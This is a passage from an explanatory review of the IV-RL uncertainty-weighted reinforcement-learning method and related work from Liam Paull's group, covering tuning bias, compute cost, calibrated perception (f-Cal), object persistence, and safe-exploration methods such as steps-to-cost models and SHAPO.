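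It is also possible that any uneven weighting helps, whether or not it reflects uncertainty. Lee and colleagues tested this for SUNRISE by drawing each weight at random between 0.5 and 1. They used the version of SlimHumanoid in which episodes can end early, and added noise with a standard deviation of 5 to the training rewards. Over ten runs, the random weights did worse than the uncertainty-based ones. They also gave a single SAC agent wider networks and five updates per step, but it still did worse than SUNRISE. These controls support the general idea behind IV-RL, though not its particular formula.

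### Could tuning explain the gains?

For each result, Mai and colleagues reported the best of three or four configurations. They selected it using the same 25 runs that produced the published score, which biases the published score upward. If four configurations were equally good and their averages differed only by chance, the highest would exceed the true value by about one standard error on average, or somewhat less if the configurations shared random seeds. Rerunning the selected configuration on 25 new seeds would remove the bias.

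Based on the spread of the 2020 SUNRISE runs, one standard error is about 225 points on Walker and about 90 on both HalfCheetah and Hopper. The leads of 1,586 points on Walker and 666 on HalfCheetah are too large for this kind of selection to explain, but it could matter on Hopper, where the gain was small.

The effect of the wider search is harder to estimate. IV-RL has settings that its baselines lack, including the minimum effective batch size and λ. Tuning these extra settings creates more chances to find a configuration that is really better, but also more chances to find one that scores well by luck. Giving every method the same number of trials would make the comparison more even, though users would still have more to tune with IV-RL.

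The IV-RL paper reports that the best value of λ is about 5 or 10, but the search it lists stops at 5. The 10 may come from a separate sensitivity test, or the list may be incomplete. If the search did stop at 5, IV-RL may have been slightly undertuned on some tasks, which would make its scores too low.

Reward scale is another reason not to carry these values over to new tasks. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes the squared errors 100 times larger, and L_BIV grows by the same factor because its weights are relative. L_LA stays the same apart from an added constant, because it divides each squared error by a predicted variance that also becomes 100 times larger. λ would therefore have to be 100 times larger to restore the balance between the two losses.

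ICLR accepted the paper as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. This reflects the reviewers' judgement and is no substitute for another group rerunning the experiments. The results had expanded since an earlier version. *IV-RL*, a 2021 workshop paper by Mai, Mani and Paull, reported better sample efficiency for DQN in two environments.

### What did the gains cost?

Training IV-SAC took 74.6 seconds per 1,000 environment steps, compared with 62.2 for the ensemble baseline and 8.3 for SAC. At those speeds, 200,000 steps take about 4.1 hours with IV-SAC, 3.5 hours with the ensemble and 28 minutes with SAC. Most of the extra time comes from training five networks. The rest of IV-RL adds about 20% to the ensemble's training time.

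Whether IV-SAC's slower training matters depends on how hard it is to collect data. A robot that acts ten times a second needs 100 seconds to collect 1,000 steps, so on similar hardware IV-SAC could train as fast as the data arrives. At 20 actions a second, the robot needs only 50 seconds, and training becomes the bottleneck. The wait may still be worthwhile if each fall damages the robot or someone has to stand it up again. In a fast simulator, where each step is nearly instant, SAC could use the same time to collect far more experience.

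The project used 12,367 days of computation, or nearly 34 years. At the speed above, 25 IV-SAC runs on each of the five continuous tasks would take about 22 days. Even allowing for differences in hardware, most of the computation must have gone into tuning, ablations and other methods. A robotics team could not repeat tuning on that scale with a physical robot. The published sample-efficiency scores also exclude the environment steps used to find good settings.

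### How do newer methods use uncertainty?

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also measure uncertainty to learn from less experience, but they use it differently. Their results come from different tasks and training budgets, and their published comparisons don't include IV-RL.

One approach is to lower an uncertain target instead of giving it less weight. Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, replace the usual target with

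$$y = r + \gamma\left(Q_{\min} - \alpha\,\sigma_Q\right)$$

where Q_min is the lowest estimate from several critics, σ_Q is the standard deviation of their estimates, and α sets the size of the penalty. If two critics estimate 48 and 52 and α is 0.2, the target uses 47.6 for the next value. IV-RL would keep an average of 50 and trust it less. Unlike weighting, subtraction acts directly against the upward bias in Q-values, though it too fails when all the critics share the same error.

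Soffair and Katz report an average gain of 18.8% over SAC at their best setting, after a million steps on six Gym tasks with five runs per task. However, the task scores in the same table work out to an average gain of only about 11%, ranging from a 38% gain on Hopper to a 29% loss on Ant. They also tested REDQ, which aims to improve sample efficiency by training many times on stored data for each new step. REDQ did not consistently beat SAC, but these runs were five times as long as those in the IV-SAC experiments and do not test early learning.

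*Uncertainty-Driven Replay Memory for Reinforcement Learning* (Rajakrishnan, Desell and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores a second copy of a step in the replay buffer if it was uncertain about the action and the reward was positive, so it trains on uncertain experiences more often. Like IV-SAC's exploration bonus, this is compatible with IV-RL even though it seems to do the opposite, because the target that follows an uncertain action can still be reliable.

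The better of the two versions had the highest average score over ten trials on four of five simplified Atari games. Its lead on Asterix was 35.2 to 34.2, well within the variation between trials. On MountainCar, both versions scored below the algorithm they extend. MountainCar's standard rewards are never above zero, so the rule would never store a second copy, and the difference may well be due to chance.

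Uncertainty can also help an agent decide when to copy a human. In *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025) give the agent recorded examples of the task. An ensemble of critics estimates the probability that the demonstrated action is better than the agent's own, and one version of the method weights imitation by that probability. For example, if the demonstrated action has an estimated value of 12 with variance 5, and the agent's own has 10 with variance 4, the weight is about 0.75. On a simulated block-stacking task, the success rate was 92%, compared with 6.4% for an existing approach given the same number of steps. Part of that efficiency comes from the demonstrations, which IV-RL does not need.

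Ensemble disagreement can be a poor measure of how much an agent still has to learn. Luis and colleagues found that using an ensemble's variance to guide exploration severely hurt performance on locomotion tasks, because the variance estimates were too large and the agent explored too much. Overestimated variances would be a bigger problem for IV-SAC's exploration bonus than for BIV, which depends only on the variances' relative sizes.

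Training an ensemble takes a lot of computation, so some researchers have looked for ways to get the same information from a single model. Zanger (2026), in *Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developed ways to estimate an ensemble's disagreement without training all its members, including one that covers uncertainty over a whole sequence of future steps. These methods estimate uncertainty that comes from limited data, whereas the variance network that failed to improve SAC estimated the spread of its targets. If the single-model estimates are accurate enough to provide BIV's weights, they could close most of the gap between 74.6 and 8.3 seconds.

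## Where else does uncertainty appear in the group's work, and what has it to do with safety?

Mila lists uncertainty, building representations of the world, and teaching robots new tasks among the problems that Paull's lab studies. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation whose AI chair he holds, names "uncertainty quantification in deep neural networks" as one of his three focuses, with applications in autonomous driving and mobile manipulation. IV-RL uses uncertainty to set how much weight each training target gets. Other projects from the group give a robot reliable error bars on what it perceives, or warn a learning agent that it may soon fail.

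### Error bars a robot can use

A self-driving car might combine distance estimates from a radar and a camera network, weighting each by one over its variance. Suppose the radar measures 10 metres with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and the network predicts 12 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The combined estimate is 11.6 metres. If the network's errors really have a standard deviation of 2 metres, the best estimate is 10.4 metres, so the network's overconfidence makes the car place the obstacle 1.2 metres further away than it should.

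*f-Cal* (Bhatt, Mani and colleagues, 2021), which Paull co-authored, trains perception networks to be calibrated, meaning that their errors are as large as their predicted variances imply. If the errors are Gaussian, about 68% of the true values should lie within one predicted standard deviation of the prediction, and about 95% within two.

Calibration is hard to check because each image usually has only one label. If the network predicts a standard deviation of 1 metre and is wrong by 3, one example is not enough to tell whether the cause is bad luck or overconfidence. f-Cal therefore uses a whole mini-batch. It divides each error by its predicted standard deviation to get *z* = (*y* − μ)/σ. If the network is calibrated, these values follow a standard normal distribution, even when some images are much harder than others.

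f-Cal then repeatedly draws *K* of the *z* values, squares them and adds them up. The sums should follow a chi-squared distribution with mean *K* and variance 2*K*. With *K* = 100, they should average 100 with a standard deviation of about 14. If every predicted standard deviation is half what it should be, they average 400. The training loss penalises the mismatch:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,D(P\,\|\,Q)$$

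Here *P* is the distribution of the sums, *Q* is the chi-squared target, *D* measures how far apart they are, and λ sets the balance between the two losses. The ordinary task loss is still needed because a network could be calibrated but useless if it ignored the image and always predicted the average label, with error bars as wide as the overall spread of the labels.

The table compares f-Cal with an ordinary variance network, using two choices of *D* (KL divergence and Wasserstein distance). KITTI and Cityscapes are driving-image datasets. Bhatt and colleagues measured calibration error by dividing the predicted distribution into equally likely intervals and checking how unevenly the real errors fell into them.

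| Task | Measure | Variance network | f-Cal, KL | f-Cal, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, KITTI | Calibration error | 2.39 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| | Depth error | 2.85 | 2.91 | 3.20 |
| Object detection, KITTI | Calibration error | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| | Detection score (higher is better) | 54.5 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| Object detection, Cityscapes | Calibration error | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| | Detection score (higher is better) | 38.3 | 38.5 | 37.2 |

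Calibration improved everywhere, and about thirtyfold for depth with KL divergence. Accuracy roughly held on Cityscapes but fell for detection on KITTI, although the paper claims no loss. Bhatt and colleagues suspect that accuracy fell because real labelling errors are not Gaussian, so the network has to distort its predictions to fit the target. In a synthetic test, the loss of accuracy shrank as the true noise became more Gaussian. SampleNet, a 2023 method that Paull also co-authored, avoids choosing the distribution's shape in advance. According to the abstract on Mila's page, it represents the predicted distribution with learned samples.

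f-Cal covers only aleatoric uncertainty. Bhatt and colleagues assume that the network is well trained and that new images resemble the old ones, so its error bars may be wrong in an unfamiliar scene. Recognising such scenes is a separate problem, called out-of-distribution detection, and ML Anthology's *Paull, Liam* lists a 2025 paper on it, GROOD, among his publications.

The network's variances must be on the same scale as the radar's, so the car can't tolerate variances that are all wrong by the same factor, although IV-RL's BIV weights can. Mai and colleagues cite f-Cal when they warn that variance networks may be badly calibrated. They mention variances that are too high, whereas Bhatt and colleagues found variance networks overconfident on KITTI, meaning that their variances were too low.

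### Is it still there?

A robot's observations also go out of date. *Perpetua* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Nashed et al., 2025) estimates the probability that something a robot has seen, such as a parked car, is still there. Suppose a car has a 50% chance of staying for an hour, and the robot's detector is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not the car is there. If the robot looks after an hour and detects no car, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the car is still there from 50% to 10%.

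Earlier filters of this kind assumed that an object that disappeared would never return. Perpetua, which Paull co-authored, adds a second filter for reappearance and lets each object have several typical lengths of stay. In a simulated room, its average error was 0.010, compared with 0.110 for the best earlier method. Its lead was much smaller in a real car park filmed from two floors of a building. From one floor, its balanced accuracy was 0.823 against 0.813. From the other it was 0.798 against 0.792, but the earlier method had the lower average error, and methods designed for forecasting were better at predicting more than ten hours ahead.

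*Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (Saavedra-Ruiz, Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) addressed this weakness by adding a prior for each object's routine, taken from past data or a large language model. The longer the robot goes without looking, the more its prediction relies on the routine rather than on old observations. In tests that included three weeks of changes in a real laboratory, the method predicted future states better than its baselines.

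### Learning to anticipate failure

An agent that learns by trial and error will make some dangerous errors. Researchers usually penalise these errors, but Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* that penalties can make an agent too cautious to learn its task. All three researchers who wrote the IV-RL paper also worked on this one.

Early in training, the agent often fails. If the penalties are heavy, the Q-network learns low values for safe states as well as dangerous ones. The agent then stops exploring, so it never collects the experience that would correct those values. Researchers call the lasting influence of early experience primacy bias. In one run with a very strict limit on failures, an agent meant to turn a pen in a simulated hand learned not to move at all. Resetting the agent periodically is a known remedy, but it caused significantly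 more failures when Mani and colleagues tried it with DQN.

They illustrated the problem in a grid world where the agent must cross an island without stepping into water. Water ends the episode with a penalty, and only the goal gives a reward. Each episode used one of four maps, so the agent could not memorise a single route. An ordinary DQN agent learned to move back and forth between two or three cells near the start, which avoided the water but rarely led to the goal. A second DQN agent, which also received its distance to the nearest water, learned an optimal policy.

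Mani and colleagues also trained two agents that model uncertainty: BootstrapDQN, which uses an ensemble, and C51, which predicts a distribution of returns. They plotted the results but did not discuss them or give scores for either agent. The test is therefore better evidence that knowing the distance helps than that general-purpose uncertainty estimates cannot replace it.

Outside a grid world, the agent cannot be given this distance and has to learn to predict it. After each episode, the method labels every state with the number of steps left before the agent reached an unsafe state. If a robot hand drops the pen at step 30, the state at step 27 gets the label 3. If the episode contains no failure, every state gets the maximum label, the safety horizon, which was 40 or 80 steps.

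A network called the steps-to-cost model learns to predict these labels from the state. It outputs a probability for each range of steps, and its loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct range. If one in five similar states led to a drop three steps later and the others led to none, the model should learn to put about 20% on the range containing 3 and 80% on the safety horizon. The method adds these probabilities to the agent's observation but does not block any actions, so the agent has to learn how to use them.

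These probabilities describe how past episodes turned out under several recent versions of the policy. Unlike disagreement in an ensemble, they do not indicate whether the model was trained on similar states, so the model can assign an unfamiliar state a high probability of being safe.

Mani and colleagues added the model to several existing algorithms and ran each version with five random seeds. One of these algorithms, CPO, maximises reward while trying to keep the expected number of failures below a limit. On the pen task, adding the model cut CPO's failures during training from 6,667 to 4,797 and raised its return from 4,154 to 7,176. The safety improvement is the firmer result, because the drop in failures is about five times the spread in plain CPO's failures (±363), while the gain in return is less than twice the spread in its return (±1,798). In simulated driving, the model raised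 the success rate of another algorithm, CRPO, from 0.22 to 0.53. Results on this task can vary widely, though. Plain CPO's success rate, for example, was 0.09 ± 0.10.

They also tested CPO with different sensors on a task where a simple robot must reach a goal while avoiding hazards.

| Sensor | Return, CPO | Return, with model | Cost per 100 steps, CPO | Cost per 100 steps, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
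| Lidar | 6.5 ± 2.9 | 11.6 ± 2.3 | 1.61 ± 0.12 | 1.49 ± 0.03 |
| Depth images | 3.8 ± 2.4 | 9.4 ± 3.9 | 1.91 ± 0.48 | 1.66 ± 0.10 |
| Colour images | 2.5 ± 1.8 | 8.1 ± 4.5 | 2.00 ± 0.33 | 1.70 ± 0.37 |

Here the model improved performance much more than safety. The paper lists cost reductions of 20% to 30%, but the reductions calculated from its averages are 7%, 13% and 15%. With images, those reductions are smaller than the spread in plain CPO's costs.

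The main limitation is that the agent must still fail in order to learn. Every state is labeled safe until the first failure, and even with the model, CPO dropped the pen thousands of times. Some of those failures could happen in another task. When Mani and colleagues trained the model on a button-pressing task and moved it to the hazard task, the agent learned faster and met its safety limit sooner. Without further training, however, the transferred model ended up performing worse than one trained on the hazard task from the start.

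The method also does not guarantee safety. It treats danger beyond the safety horizon the same as no danger, and Mani and colleagues give the example of a long one-way track that ends in an unsafe state. The model also does not distinguish minor harm from severe harm.

### A more pessimistic policy

*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026), again with all three IV-RL authors, changes how the agent learns from experience, whereas the steps-to-cost model changes what it observes. SHAPO first looks for the slightly different policy that should perform worst, within a limit on how far the action probabilities may move. It then works out which changes would improve that worse policy and applies them to the original. The idea is that, with limited data, one cannot rule out that the original policy is really as bad as the worse one.

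This makes rare mistakes count for more. For a Gaussian policy, in the limit the paper uses for illustration, a harmful action three standard deviations from the policy's average changes the policy about 30% more than it normally would, while an equally rare beneficial action changes it about 24% less. IV-RL, by contrast, gives less weight to an uncertain target whether it is high or low. The difference makes sense because IV-RL is meant to estimate values accurately, while SHAPO is meant to avoid the more harmful kind of mistake.

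SHAPO is only loosely linked to epistemic uncertainty. In the derivation, the limit on the search should shrink as data accumulates, but the main version keeps it constant, so it in effect grows more pessimistic over time. If the limit is 0.0001, the most common setting, and every step counts as independent evidence, the worse policy is at about the 8th percentile after 10,000 steps and 14 standard deviations below the average after a million. Consecutive steps are far from independent, so the real figures are less extreme, though by an unknown amount.

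In simulated navigation and walking tasks, with five seeds each, SHAPO improved safety, performance or both for every algorithm that Mani and colleagues tried. They tuned only SHAPO's own settings and left the baselines at values others had already optimised, which gave SHAPO some advantage. With SHAPO, training on one task took 100 minutes instead of 85. In a separate test without safety constraints, SHAPO helped on Ant and Walker, where a fall can end the episode, but did little on HalfCheetah, where it cannot. This is the pattern to expect if SHAPO works by preventing rare disasters.

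### Ethics and energy use

In both papers, safety means avoiding events such as collisions, falls and dropped objects. This technical definition for robots doesn't imply any particular view on the wider risks of AI.

In the IV-RL paper's ethics statement, Mai and colleagues call the method "agnostic to the applications" and say that it raises no particular ethical issue in itself. They urge users to think carefully about the issues in their own field, such as medicine, robotics or finance. The IV-RL paper and both safety papers acknowledge funding from a project backed by a Québec aerospace research consortium, and the SHAPO paper names Bombardier, Bell Textron, CAE and Thales among the partners.

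Mai and colleagues also treat environmental sustainability as an ethical issue. They estimate that their experiments emitted 2,161 kg of CO₂ equivalent, about as much as driving an average car 8,730 km. This estimate is somewhat high because they assumed that the processors always ran at full power. Emissions were low for so much computation because the electricity they used produced only 0.028 kg of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour.
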